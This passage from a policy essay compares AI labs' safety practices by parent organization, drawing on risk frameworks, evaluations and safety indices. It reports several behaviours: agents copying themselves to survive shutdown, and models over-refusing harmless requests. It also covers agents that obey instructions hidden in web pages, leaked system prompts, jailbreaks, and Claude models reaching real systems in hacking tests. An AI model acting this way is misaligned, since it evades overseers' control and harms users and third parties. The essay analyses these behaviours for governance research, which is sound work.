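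The framework's main ideas also have a traceable source outside the Chinese state. *Towards AI-45° Law* (2024), the paper that introduced the yellow line, presents it as an extension of existing policies such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. (The "45°" refers to a graph on which capability and safety rise at the same rate.) Outside ideas probably also reached the Shanghai lab through Concordia, which has worked with both the lab and DeepSeek and wrote the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) with staff from Z.ai. So one organization has helped a state lab, a hedge fund's lab and a university spin-off think about catastrophic risk. Professional networks explain the Shanghai lab's framework better than anything the lab could have learned from the city government.

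### What the February tests measured

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, updated the lab's tests in five areas. To measure hacking ability, they gave AI agents five attempts to exploit each of 17 known software flaws, each on a single computer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 exploited ten and Grok 4 exploited one. Agents did worse on networks that mixed vulnerable computers with secure ones, because they wasted effort on the secure ones. None could complete an attack that required breaking into one part of a network and then moving to the next.

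These results covered models available by the end of January 2026 and are probably out of date. In August, the newsletter AI Safety in China reported in a headline that the risk indices on Concordia's monitoring platform had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold.

Another test put an agent in charge of a service running on a cluster of computers while an automatic process kept shutting down its copies. To succeed, the agent had to set up a separate copy that the process wouldn't touch. Claude 3.7 Sonnet in its ordinary mode succeeded in 70% of runs, DeepSeek-V3 in 50%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 20%, though Gemini made the most surplus copies.

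Liu and colleagues call this self-replication and describe it as an "escape", but the evidence for that is weaker than it sounds. The instructions told the agent to keep its service available whatever happened, so making a copy was a reasonable way to obey. Claude's weights also stay on servers that Anthropic controls, so Claude can only have copied the program around the model, not the model itself. The test does show that agents given an open-ended goal may use far more computing power than anyone intended.

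The lab also reported that some of its remedies failed. It tested agents on software repositories that contained malicious code, then added a reminder to treat outside code as potentially unsafe. The rate of successful attacks fell from 84% to 21% for GPT-5.2 but stayed at 89% for ByteDance's Seed-OSS.

However, the report contradicts itself on whether any model got past a working web firewall. According to its text, none did, but its results show that three did in one of three challenges. Claude Sonnet 4.5 has the highest overall score either way, but readers would particularly want to know whether AI can get past ordinary defences. A reviewer from outside the team would probably have caught the mistake.

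### Whose releases the lab restrains

A lab can study risk well without holding back any of its own models. Shanghai AI Laboratory mostly evaluates other developers' models. All 18 models in its 2025 report came from other developers, as did all 13 in the main list for 2026. The lab had its own large model by then, having published *Intern-S1* (2025), the technical report on a model for scientific work, six months before the second set of evaluations. *Intern-S1-Pro* (2026), published in March, describes a successor with about a trillion parameters.

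Most of the models the lab tested in 2025 fell in the yellow zone for persuasion, so Intern-S1 might well too. Yellow models are supposed to have a controlled deployment, but the lab released Intern-S1's weights for anyone to download, which seems to leave little way to control the model. The lab may have checked it privately and rated it green. It might also reply that the framework is an example for the industry rather than a promise about its own releases. That would be fair, but the framework would then be evidence of what the lab studies, not of how carefully it behaves.

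The lab's other public role is diplomatic. The lab belongs to the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network of institutions that China launched in February 2025 as its counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. Singer and colleagues found that the network mainly represents China abroad. It doesn't test models itself, although some of its members do, and it places no binding requirements on Chinese developers. Singer and colleagues suspect that the government supports the network largely to gain a part in international discussions. The lab's director, Zhou Bowen, also served in a personal capacity on the steering committee for an international meeting of safety researchers in May 2026 (Casper and Mindermann, 2026, *Singapore Consensus 2026*).

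Concern for national standing can lead a government to support safety work. If publishing risk evaluations earns a country a place at international meetings, its government has a reason to fund them. It has much less reason to delay its own lab's models, because a delay would earn little credit abroad and might make the country look as if it were falling behind.

### Two signatories in Abu Dhabi

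When the Technology Innovation Institute (TII) signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024, its chief executive, Najwa Aaraj, said the institute was a "firm believer" in trusted and secure AI and was committed to making its models open-source (The National, *UAE developers join Google and Microsoft in global AI safety pledge*, 2024). These two aims can conflict because an open release is permanent.

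The promised safety frameworks were due before the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks concludes AI Seoul*. TII seems to have missed the deadline. METR (2025), an organization that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with published frameworks that March, and TII wasn't among them. A later version of the list, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, includes several newer frameworks but the same twelve companies. METR could have overlooked a TII framework, although it was looking specifically for such documents.

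The institute does some safety work on its models. *Falcon-H1R* (Chaabane, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) describes a reasoning model with 7 billion parameters whose training data included safety examples, in a mixed category with general chat and the use of software tools. The main text covers reasoning and efficiency, including a score of 88.1% on a mathematics competition, and the safety evaluation is in the last appendix.

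TII has a decent excuse for not keeping its promise. Falcon-H1R is tiny compared with DeepSeek's models, and its developers compare it with models up to about seven times its size. A model that small is unlikely to give an attacker anything that larger open models don't already offer, so a framework for frontier risks might never affect a Falcon release. But TII knew how large its models were when it made the promise, and could have kept it by publishing a short explanation of why they fall below any dangerous level.

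G42, a technology group also based in Abu Dhabi, signed the same commitments and did publish a framework. Its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates, and its shareholders include Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi sovereign wealth fund. G42 announced the framework on 6 February 2025, just before the Paris summit (G42, 2025). The framework sets thresholds for biological and cyber risks beyond which a model needs stronger safeguards. SaferAI, a French nonprofit, and METR helped develop it, and it was still on G42's website in May 2026.

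G42 also set up a governance board to oversee its models. Finance Middle East reports that the company's own executives lead the board, including its heads of responsible AI and technology risk. G42 promised an annual external review and public reports on the findings. If the reviewers are free to publish criticism, this arrangement would provide more outside scrutiny than TII has offered, but the reviews will count as safety practice only once they have been carried out.

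Having a state parent can't explain why G42 published a framework and TII didn't, because the same government backs both. The difference may come from their business partners. Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in April 2024, and G42 needs American permission to import advanced chips, so it had to persuade both Microsoft and American officials that it could be trusted with powerful technology. TII gives its models away and relies on government funding, so fewer outsiders could insist on a framework.

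### Answering to the public

The usual argument for state caution is that a government lab answers to the public, which will blame it for a disaster but won't share in any profits. Shanghai and Abu Dhabi are poor places to test this because voters can't remove either government. The labs answer to officials, who may care about public anger but can also keep an embarrassing incident quiet.

NASA is a fairer test because it answers to an elected Congress and works in public. Public accountability worked well after each accident. Investigators obtained the records and published harsh conclusions, while High-Flyer's clients never got that much information. Accountability worked much less well before the accidents, when Congress and the White House could see the schedule and the budget but not the problem with the foam. Politicians notice a late launch immediately, but they never learn how much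 danger the crew was in if the launch goes well.

A state AI lab is harder to hold accountable than a space agency. When a shuttle breaks up, everyone knows which agency was flying it, but the public can't hold a lab responsible for misuse that nobody traces to its model. This evidence suggests that the lack of commercial pressure lets a state lab be cautious but gives it no particular reason to be.

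### When the overseer is also the owner

The second claim is that state labs are less open to outside challenge, because the government that should restrain them also wants them to succeed. The United States had this problem with nuclear power. The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted the industry and regulated its safety. Critics complained that it put promotion first, and in 1974 Congress split the agency and gave safety regulation to a new one.

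In *When Governments Regulate Governments* (2016), the political scientists David Konisky and Manuel Teodoro used statistics to compare how public and private organizations in the United States complied with laws on clean air and safe drinking water. They found that public organizations broke the rules more often and were less likely to be penalized. A fine on a town's water supplier falls on the town's residents rather than on shareholders, and the supplier has political allies. Chinese AI labs differ greatly from American water suppliers, but a regulator would have similar reasons to be lenient with a lab that belongs to its own government.

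The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that China's internet regulator guided the national AI safety framework and that leading research labs helped write it. Labs understand the technology, and regulators in many countries consult the organizations they oversee. This becomes a problem when nobody involved has both the knowledge and a reason to object, which could easily happen under China's arrangements.

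In July 2025 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a think tank under the industry ministry, rated the safety of 15 models. Nine came from Alibaba, four from Zhipu and two from DeepSeek, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. The academy rated nine of the 15 as medium risk, but most of the test results it has published don't identify the models. AI Safety in China reports that the academy has also widened its benchmark to cover frontier risks.

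None of those 15 models came from a state lab. Like Shanghai AI Laboratory, the academy tested other developers' models. This may be innocent, since far more people use Alibaba's and DeepSeek's models than Intern-S1, and a tester with limited time should start with the popular ones. But if the academy still leaves out Intern models as they become more capable, companies will face official scrutiny that the state's own lab does not.

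The best counterargument is that the two state labs have released models with open weights. Anyone can download Falcon or Intern-S1 and test it without permission, which is more than outsiders can do with Anthropic's or OpenAI's best models. This makes the state labs unusually easy to examine but not easy to influence, because outsiders can only start testing once the weights are public, when it is too late to stop the release.

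In the bank supervisors' terms, outside researchers may have the incentive and competence to challenge a state lab but lack the influence. The lab's sponsors have that influence but may have no incentive to use it. Concordia already works with Shanghai AI Laboratory and could assess the next Intern model on the terms it agreed with DeepSeek, preferably before the lab releases the weights.

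## Labs founded by universities

Academics routinely criticize one another's work, publish their methods and share data. These habits make a university seem a better parent for a careful lab than a hedge fund or a ministry, but peer review and ethics boards were not designed to protect the public from finished products.

### What the norms of science cover

In 1942 the sociologist Robert Merton described four norms of modern science. His "communism" means that findings belong to everyone and scientists shouldn't keep them secret. Universalism means judging a claim by impersonal standards, whoever makes it. Disinterestedness means working for the sake of knowledge rather than private gain, and organized skepticism means the community tests claims before accepting them.

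These norms are ideals, and scientists also compete hard for credit, which usually goes to whoever publishes first. At an AI lab, the norms would favour releasing data and code, reporting bad test results along with good ones, and letting rivals check the work. But a researcher could follow all four norms and still publish instructions for making a dangerous virus, as long as the instructions were freely available, impartial and thoroughly checked.

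### Ethics boards and people outside the study

American universities have ethics boards largely because of scandals such as the Tuskegee study, in which government doctors left Black men with syphilis untreated for decades. A board asks what could happen to participants and whether they have agreed to the risk. Training a language model on public web pages usually involves no participants. Under federal rules, boards also should not consider the possible long-range effects of applying a study's findings. A researcher may therefore need a board's approval to watch twenty volunteers use a chatbot, but not to release the chatbot to millions of people.

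Stanford tried to fill this gap with an Ethics and Society Review, which *ESR* (2021) describes. Researchers who win a grant from the university's main AI funding programme can't receive the money until they complete the review. They write a short statement of the project's main risks to society and how they plan to reduce them. A panel of academics from across the campus reads the statement and can ask for changes.

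In its first year the panel reviewed 41 proposals. Its most common concerns were harm to minority groups, the need to involve more of the people affected, possible misuse, and gaps in the data. Among researchers who gave feedback, 58% thought the review had influenced their project's design, and all were willing to go through it again. These answers are encouraging, but they are self-reported, and nobody compared the projects with similar ones that had skipped the review.

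Reviewers who see only a proposal also can't know what the finished model will be able to do, and a lab with its own money never has to apply. Other funders ask about a project's wider effects too, but *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021) points out that they mostly ask about benefits, so applicants have little reason to mention harms.

Conferences can provide another ethics review when the research is finished. According to *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (2026), NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, accepted several papers conditionally and rejected one on ethical grounds in 2021. The chairs of ICLR, another leading conference, screened 190 papers with ethics flags in 2023. But a conference that rejects a paper can't stop its authors from putting the model online.

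### Apertus and its training data

The Swiss universities behind Apertus took particular care over its training data. Website owners can use a file called robots.txt to tell AI companies' crawlers to keep out. Developers who respect these files usually check them only when they collect a page, so they miss later objections. According to *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025), the project checked the files of up to two million large sites as they stood in January 2025 and deleted blocked pages from data going back to 2013. This removed about 8% of the English text and 4% of the multilingual text. If a site's file was unavailable, the project kept its pages.

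The project also removed email addresses and bank account numbers from most of the data, and dropped the 5% of documents that its classifiers rated most toxic in each of nine languages. To keep the model from memorizing passages, the team used a training method that skips some words in each text. To test this, they planted extracts from old books in the data, some of them 128 times. The model closely reproduced only 22 of the 10,672 extracts. The 22 came from works such as the Bible and Shakespeare's plays, which also appeared many times elsewhere in the data.

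The team added a little deliberately poisoned text so that researchers could study its effects, an experiment few companies would run on their main model. This kind of curiosity seems to come from the project's academic origins. Its care over consent also has a legal explanation, because the team designed the filters to comply with the EU's AI Act.

The Apertus team didn't try to make its models resist jailbreaks, because anyone who downloads a model can retrain it to stop refusing. On HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, the larger Apertus model complied with 10.3% of plain requests and 36.2% of those that used human-written jailbreaks. Its overall rate was 31.9%, compared with 38.8% for Meta's Llama 3.3 and 8.0% for EuroLLM-22B, another fully open model.

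The team therefore tested weapons questions on a jailbroken version, which is closer to what an attacker would use. The model gave fragments of instructions with some worrying ingredients, but nothing more useful than what is easily available elsewhere. It also failed to recognize procedures that experts know could produce household weapons, and gave only general warnings about them. Hernández-Cano and colleagues found this reassuring, since a model that can't recognize a working procedure is unlikely to recommend it. But such a model also can't recognize that it should refuse a request for help with that procedure.

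The Apertus project found no problem serious enough to delay the release, though the model was worse at resisting false medical claims in less common languages. It set up a public page where people can report bad answers. Although the project was very open, it carried out the tests and judged the results itself, so no independent validator had the power to stop the release.

### MBZUAI's K2 models

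The Institute of Foundation Models at MBZUAI, a university in Abu Dhabi, publishes even more of its work. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes six models, the largest with 375 billion parameters. The institute's K2 team released 380 versions saved at different stages of training, along with 21.6 terabytes of training data, the logs and the code. A researcher who finds an unwanted behavior in a finished model can look for the stage at which it appeared and the data that may have caused it.

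The team also published safety results that are unfavorable to its models. It tested K2-Horizon and three rivals as agents that could browse the web, edit files and run code, using 311 tasks, of which 254 were malicious and 57 were harmless. The table shows how often each model avoided giving usable help with the malicious tasks and how often it completed the harmless ones.

| | K2-Horizon | Z.ai's GLM-5.2 | Moonshot's Kimi K3 | DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
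|---|---|---|---|---|
| No usable help, all malicious tasks | 58.3% | 71.6% | 65.4% | 58.7% |
| No usable help, direct requests | 66.0% | 77.3% | 74.7% | 65.5% |
| No usable help, instructions hidden in web pages or files | 37.5% | 55.0% | 40.0% | 40.0% |
| Harmless tasks completed | 86.0% | 77.2% | 89.5% | 86.0% |

K2-Horizon did worst when an attacker hid instructions in material it read while doing an honest user's task, fully refusing only one of 40 such attacks. The K2 team explains that the model recognizes the vocabulary of an attack better than the meaning of its own actions. In conversation, by contrast, the largest model scored 0.976 out of 1 for refusing plainly harmful requests. Each agent ran each task only once, so small differences between models mean little.

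The team concludes that the results don't support letting any of the six models work unattended or with broad powers. That is an unusually frank warning about models it built for agentic work. But the team released the models with the weakness still there, and people who download them can ignore the warning.

The safety tests also left out chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, deception and persuasion. They included four sets of questions about the United Arab Emirates, covering harmful requests, controversial subjects and knowledge of the country and its leadership. The model declined to answer 12% of the controversial questions, down from 29.5% for its predecessor. Testing a model on local subjects is reasonable, but the decision to do this before testing for help with biological weapons may partly reflect the influence of the government that founded the university.

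The earlier K2 models had known weaknesses too. *K2-V2* (2025) reports a score of 0.11 on a set of harmless requests worded to look dangerous, so the model wrongly refused most of them. K2-Horizon refuses fewer harmless requests but is slightly easier to jailbreak. K2-Think, a reasoning model from September 2025, sometimes revealed its hidden instructions or helped with cyberattacks in its developers' own tests (*K2-Think*, 2025).

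Soon after K2-Think's release, the security firm Adversa AI reported that the model displayed its reasoning, including why it had refused a request, so an attacker could use each refusal to improve the next attempt. Seeing the reasoning also helps honest users understand the model's mistakes.

### Checking a model and losing control of it

Many academics regard openness itself as a safety practice. Popa (2026), in *Zhipu's founder makes the case for open frontier AI*, reports that Tang Jie, the Tsinghua professor who co-founded Z.ai, thinks AI security comes from openness rather than barriers.

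A case from image generation supports him, up to a point. In 2022 the German nonprofit LAION published an index of more than five billion captioned images, which developers used to train image generators. In December 2023 Stanford researchers reported that the index linked to more than a thousand images of child sexual abuse, and LAION took it down. The researchers couldn't have checked a company's secret dataset in the same way. But copies of the index stayed in circulation, as did models already trained on it.

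Outsiders have also examined Z.ai's models quickly. The company released GLM-5.2's weights on 16 June 2026. Nine days later, Axios reported in *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) that two security firms had found the model about as good as leading American models at investigating attacks and discovering software flaws. CAISI (2026) completed the US government's assessment on 8 July and judged the model's hacking ability similar to that of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February.

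Testers could probably have done much of this work through a paid interface, but they need the weights to study a model's internals or to retrain it as a determined attacker would. A lab can allow these valuable tests by lending the weights to a few trusted evaluators, without releasing them to everyone.

The case against open weights is that when outsiders find a flaw, the lab can't fix the copies people have already downloaded. It can publish a safer version of the model, but attackers can keep the old one and, as Axios notes, remove its safety controls.

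Data and methods are usually safer to share than weights, although they can also help someone build a dangerous model. The risk of releasing weights, which is irreversible, depends on what the model can do. Releasing Apertus was probably a small risk because the jailbroken version gave testers little information they couldn't find elsewhere. The risk from K2-Horizon is harder to judge because its team published no comparable test for weapons risks. DeepSeek, which has no university parent, at least has a policy that calls for assessing chemical and biological risks before it releases weights.

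### Z.ai after Tsinghua

Z.ai is the best case for examining whether academic habits survive commercial growth. In 2022, the company, then called Zhipu, and its founders' research group at Tsinghua released the weights, code and training logs of GLM-130B, a large language model. Z.ai listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. It still releases the weights of its leading models, but not their training data.

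In August, Z.ai delayed one of these releases. It announced GLM-5.3 on the 14th but withheld the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). In the model card, *GLM-5.3*, the company wrote that the model's hacking ability "developed faster than we expected". Cornelißen (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, notes that its score on ExploitBench, which tests the ability to exploit software flaws, rose from 24.4 to 54.4. Z.ai had used the same base model as for GLM-5.2 and changed only the later training, so even its developers had trouble predicting the result. A panel like Stanford's, reading a proposal months earlier, would have had little chance of predicting it.

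Z.ai publicly gave safety as its reason for delaying the release of GLM-5.3's open weights. A researcher at Concordia AI, quoted in *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026), knew of no earlier case of a Chinese lab doing so. Trusted partners could use the model during the delay. *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026) adds that Z.ai also launched a service that uses GLM-5.3 to scan code for flaws. Defenders therefore had a short head start, as they do when a security researcher tells a software company about a flaw before publishing it.

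Two weeks is little time to repair the world's software. Z.ai had also trained the model to refuse malicious tasks and added systems to screen requests and monitor its work, but people who download the weights can bypass all these safeguards. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic instead require organizations to register before using their most capable hacking models.

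The licence adds little protection. According to 凤凰网's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026), the licence requires a security review only from organizations with annual revenue above $10 billion that want to offer the model as a service. That covers cloud companies with many customers, but not a criminal group or a small firm with careless controls.

Z.ai's delay came two months before Moonshot announced its own limits on hacking skills, so Z.ai wasn't copying Moonshot. But by then AI agents had escaped test environments and hacked outside systems in several incidents, and American labs were already restricting similar models. No public evidence links the decision to Tsinghua. The professional customs of security researchers, who work in companies as well as universities, explain the delay at least as well as Tsinghua's influence would.

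Z.ai seems more willing than its Chinese rivals to answer questions. It was the only one of the three Chinese companies in the Future of Life Institute's 2026 index to complete the survey. This fits the prediction that a university's lab would disclose more, though three companies are a very small sample. Z.ai's round-the-clock duty roster and emergency drill don't fit the prediction that such a lab would respond poorly to incidents. It probably needed these practices once it had paying customers.

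Criticism from inside the company is harder to find. Z.ai replied on whistleblowing only that nothing had changed since the previous year, which let it skip the rest of the section. Google DeepMind gave the same reply, so this proves little by itself, but the institute also found no clear channel at Z.ai for reporting concerns. Employees of a listed company have much less protection than tenured professors, who can attack a colleague's work in public and keep their jobs. The employees need a written policy to make up some of the difference.

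Z.ai's practice of releasing open weights can be traced to its academic founders and continued after its stock market listing, but DeepSeek and Tencent release weights too, and openness also attracts customers. The clearest gap is the safety framework that Z.ai promised at Seoul, which was still missing in mid-2026. Outsiders can read GLM-5.3's hacking scores and download the model, but without the framework they can't tell how close it came to a level at which Z.ai would have withheld it.

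## What comparisons across labs show

DeepSeek, Z.ai and Shanghai AI Laboratory differ in so many ways that examining them separately can't isolate the effect of the parent organization. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index helps because the institute assesses nine companies on the same questions. But it designed the index to put pressure on companies, not to explain why their scores differ.

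### How the scores work

The Summer 2026 edition has 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance, and information sharing. Staff collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 and sent every company a survey, which five of the nine answered. Seven outside experts then gave letter grades for the domains they knew best, and each decided how much to weight each indicator. The institute converted the letters to numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F. It averaged the reviewers' grades within each domain and then averaged the six domain scores.

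Very small gaps between labs' overall scores are not meaningful. If five reviewers grade a domain and one raises a lab's grade from D- (0.7) to D (1.0), the lab's overall score rises by 0.01, which is the difference between Z.ai and Alibaba. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell how much the reviewers disagreed.

### Sorting by parent, then by country

| Parent | Lab | Owner's country | Score | Answered the survey |
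|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedge fund | DeepSeek | China | 0.47 | No |
| University | Z.ai | China | 0.88 | Yes |
| Technology company | Google DeepMind | US | 2.01 | Yes |
| Technology company | Meta | US | 1.32 | Yes |
| Technology company | Alibaba | China | 0.87 | No |
| None at founding (start-up) | Anthropic | US | 2.66 | Yes |
| None at founding (start-up) | OpenAI | US | 2.28 | Yes |
| None at founding (start-up) | xAI | US | 0.65 | No |
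| None at founding (start-up) | Mistral | France | 0.33 | No |

DeepSeek, the hedge fund's lab, scores about 0.9 below the other eight labs, which average 1.38. But five of those eight have American owners, and the American labs average 1.78, compared with 0.74 for the Chinese ones. DeepSeek trails the other two Chinese labs by only about 0.4, so more than half of the apparent finance effect disappears when we compare labs within one country.

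The five US-owned labs span about 2.0 points, with Anthropic at one end and xAI at the other. Both began as independent American start-ups, though SpaceX acquired xAI in February 2026. Labs from the same country with the same kind of origin can therefore differ five times as much as DeepSeek differs from its Chinese peers.

The averages also depend on how we classify a single lab. With Google DeepMind in the technology group, that group averages 1.40 and the start-ups average 1.48. But Google DeepMind grew out of a London start-up, and if we count it as one, the averages become 1.10 and 1.59. The gap between the groups then grows from 0.08 to 0.49, which is larger than the gap between DeepSeek and Z.ai.

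All three Chinese labs got an F in two domains, risk assessment and existential safety. DeepSeek did worse than Z.ai in current harms (D- against C-), safety frameworks (F against D-) and information sharing (D- against D). Half of the difference in those grades comes from current harms, which depends heavily on how models perform in safety tests. Poor test results could reflect weak safety training or a small budget for it, but we can learn little from them about the bonuses and reporting lines that a lab might take from a fund.

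### Why one finance lab isn't enough

We can think of DeepSeek's score as a sum:

DeepSeek's score = effect of working in China + effect of a finance parent + everything particular to DeepSeek

The last term includes Liang's priorities, the lab's size and its three years without outside investors. We can roughly estimate the first term from Z.ai and Alibaba, but we can't use the index to separate the other two. DeepSeek would get the same score if having a finance parent lowered a lab's score by 0.4 points and DeepSeek were otherwise typical of Chinese labs, or if having a finance parent raised the score by 0.5 points and DeepSeek's other features lowered it by 0.9.

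DeepSeek's last place among the three Chinese labs is also weak evidence that parent organizations affect safety practice. If they made no difference, the finance lab would still come last a third of the time.

The Future of Life Institute commented that the Chinese ratings largely reflect regulation, which fits the law-and-competition view. Regulation could explain why the three scores are low and fairly close together, but not why DeepSeek did worse than the other two, since the same law applies to all of them.

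The institute also admits that it is difficult to compare Chinese and American companies fairly. American companies often make voluntary promises, whereas Chinese companies often have draft rules and government standards to follow before any binding law exists. It isn't obvious which companies are more likely to do what these documents call for. The institute gave its reviewers a summary of the relevant Chinese rules for each domain and left them to decide.

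### What the grades miss

Every lab that answered the survey scored higher than every lab that didn't, though Z.ai beat Alibaba by only 0.01. The five that answered averaged 1.83 and the other four 0.58. Answering is one of the 37 indicators, and the answers also provide evidence for others. xAI had answered previous surveys but not this one, and it fell from fourth place to seventh. More careful labs may also be more willing to answer, so the survey may not account for the whole difference. It can't explain the gap between DeepSeek and Alibaba, since neither answered.

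The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it often can't tell whether a lab does little on safety or just discloses little. It also warns that its focus on documented practices may undervalue safety culture. That is a serious limitation here, because culture is what a lab is thought to inherit from its parent organization.

The institute chose companies mainly for the capability of their models and their continued investment in new ones, and it included no state-founded labs. The scores therefore can't show whether governments are good or bad parent organizations.

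The grades also predate DeepSeek's risk policy by six months. If reviewers gave that policy a C-, as they did Meta's framework, DeepSeek's overall score would rise by up to 0.28. If Concordia's paid assessment also raised DeepSeek's risk assessment grade from F to D-, the score would rise by up to 0.12 more. DeepSeek could then reach 0.87, level with Alibaba. Reviewers might be less generous, since Concordia published its findings after the model's release. But a gap that two recent documents could close is weak evidence of any lasting influence from DeepSeek's founding.

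### A second index

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies only on what they disclose, from training data to the handling of misuse, using 100 yes-or-no items. The average score was 41. IBM scored 95, Writer 72, AI21 Labs 66, Amazon 39 and Midjourney 14. The other eight companies also appear in the safety index.

| Lab | Safety index, July 2026 (maximum 4.3) | Transparency index, December 2025 (maximum 100) |
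|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | 46 |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | 35 |
| Google / Google DeepMind | 2.01 | 41 |
| Meta | 1.32 | 31 |
| Alibaba | 0.87 | 26 |
| xAI | 0.65 | 14 |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | 32 |
| Mistral | 0.33 | 18 |

The two rankings are fairly similar, with a rank correlation of 0.79 (identical rankings would give 1). DeepSeek moves the most, from seventh of eight to fourth. It also scores six points higher than Alibaba, so the supposed disadvantage of a finance parent reverses.

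DeepSeek earned points on nine items that Alibaba missed, and Alibaba on three that DeepSeek missed. Three of DeepSeek's nine concern computing, where it disclosed details such as its hardware and how long the final training run took. This is more evidence against the prediction that a quant fund's lab would be unusually secretive about its methods. DeepSeek does disclose little about how it acquires data. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* gives it no points on the items about naming its web crawler or its sources of licensed data. But DeepSeek and Alibaba each scored on only two of the 12 items about acquiring data, so this secrecy isn't distinctive.

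DeepSeek's six-point lead may simply reflect its response to the researchers. Wan and colleagues drafted reports on both Chinese companies and invited each to respond. DeepSeek did, and Alibaba apparently didn't. Scores rose by an average of 9.7 points during this phase, mostly because of what companies told the researchers. DeepSeek also looks better in this index than in the other one, whose survey it ignored.

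The two Chinese companies, DeepSeek and Alibaba, got the same result on 88 of the 100 items. That figure overstates the support for the view that law makes labs alike, because companies that disclose little will match on many items that both left blank. Alibaba also matched xAI on 84. Counting only the items that at least one company in a pair disclosed is more informative. DeepSeek and Alibaba both disclosed 23 of 35 such items (66%), while Alibaba and xAI both disclosed 12 of 28 (43%). Chinese labs do seem to resemble each other, but common rules aren't the only possible cause. Anthropic and OpenAI both disclosed 33 of 48 (69%), and Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI.

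Wan and colleagues conclude that a company's score mostly reflects how highly it prioritises transparency, because companies under similar pressures scored so differently. IBM and Meta were four points apart in 2024 and 64 points apart a year later. Neither had acquired a new parent, which favours an explanation based on leaders' choices. However, the researchers had rewritten the index, keeping only nine of the 100 items unchanged, so some of the change comes from the new questions. Customers seem to matter too, since the four companies that sell mainly to businesses scored on average more than twice as high as the seven that serve both businesses and consumers.

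The second index doesn't help assess universities or governments as parents. Z.ai didn't reply to the researchers, who also excluded academic and nonprofit developers because such developers' practices "naturally differ from profit-seeking companies". That may well be true, but a comparison of parent organizations would need to test a similar claim.

### Better tests

Researchers could start by choosing labs in one country with similar size and customers and the same approach to open weights, before looking at their safety records. China now has two labs that came out of quant funds, DeepSeek and IQuest, with different founders. Suppose researchers ranked these two and five otherwise similar Chinese labs on safety. Seven labs form 21 possible pairs, so if parent organizations made no difference, the two finance labs would rank in the bottom two about 5% of the time. Finding them there would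 suggest that parents matter, though the two labs could still share some other disadvantage, such as being young.

The researchers should measure conduct directly to avoid rewarding labs for good paperwork. They could run the same safety tests on the weights downloaded from each lab. They could also report an equally dangerous flaw to each lab and time the response.

Comparing the same lab before and after a change of ownership would remove many of the differences between labs. Z.ai listed on the stock market in January 2026, between two editions of the safety index, and its grade slipped from D to D-. Alibaba, whose parent company was already listed, stayed at D-. The listing may not have caused Z.ai's decline, because DeepSeek fell further, from D to F, on evidence from before its outside investors could have had much influence. The institute had also added two indicators and a reviewer.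 A convincing test would need several editions before and after the change, with the same indicators throughout.

Tracking practices as staff move would be harder, but it would come closest to observing inheritance. Researchers would pick a specific rule, such as who must approve a release, and collect dated versions of it from both the parent and the lab. If staff carried the rule, it should appear at the lab after someone from the parent arrives, and not at similar labs that hired nobody from there. Researchers would also have to rule out copying from published documents. For example, DeepSeek's new policy refers to red lines that Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia had already published, so the two labs could share them without any staff moving between them.

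The three views predict different results:

| Test | Origin persists | Law and competition dominate | Founders and resources decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched labs in one country | Finance-founded labs differ from the others in a consistent direction | The parent predicts nothing | Differences follow founders' concerns and budgets, whatever the parent |
| Same lab, new owners | Old practices survive | Practices shift towards what investors, customers and regulators want | Practices last while the founder controls the lab and has enough money |
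| Staff who move | The parent's practices arrive with its former staff | Labs adopt the same practice at about the same time, whoever they hire | A practice takes hold only if the newcomer or the founder has the power to impose it |

New investors at DeepSeek won't show whether its safety practice comes from Liang or from High-Flyer's culture while Liang still controls the lab. It would be more revealing if he handed control to an outsider and most of the early staff from High-Flyer stayed.

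The Future of Life Institute may drop DeepSeek from its safety index. DeepSeek had no model among the ten most capable when the institute selected companies in April, and the institute kept it for only one more edition. DeepSeek released V4 after the selection date, which may earn it a place in the next edition. If it doesn't, the index will lose its only finance-founded lab just after that lab acquired its first outside owners and adopted its first risk policy.

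## Whether bank-style model validation would work for AI labs

Large American banks adopted model validation under pressure from supervisors rather than inheriting it from their founders, and banks with very different histories ended up with much the same model inventories, validators and reviews. An AI lab could presumably adopt the routine too, whatever its parent was like. Even if a quant fund's lab had never separated the people who check models from the people who build them, it could hire validators and let them delay a release.

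At AI labs, the staff who judge whether a model is ready are often the ones who want to launch it, which is the problem validation was meant to solve. Preparing for an outside check can also reveal things that insiders have missed. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company searched about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests for cases in which its Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real systems. The instructions told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. The search found three incidents. In August, before the outside evaluator METR had assessed anything, staff gathering the transcripts it had requested found a batch that the search had missed, which led them to a fourth incident.

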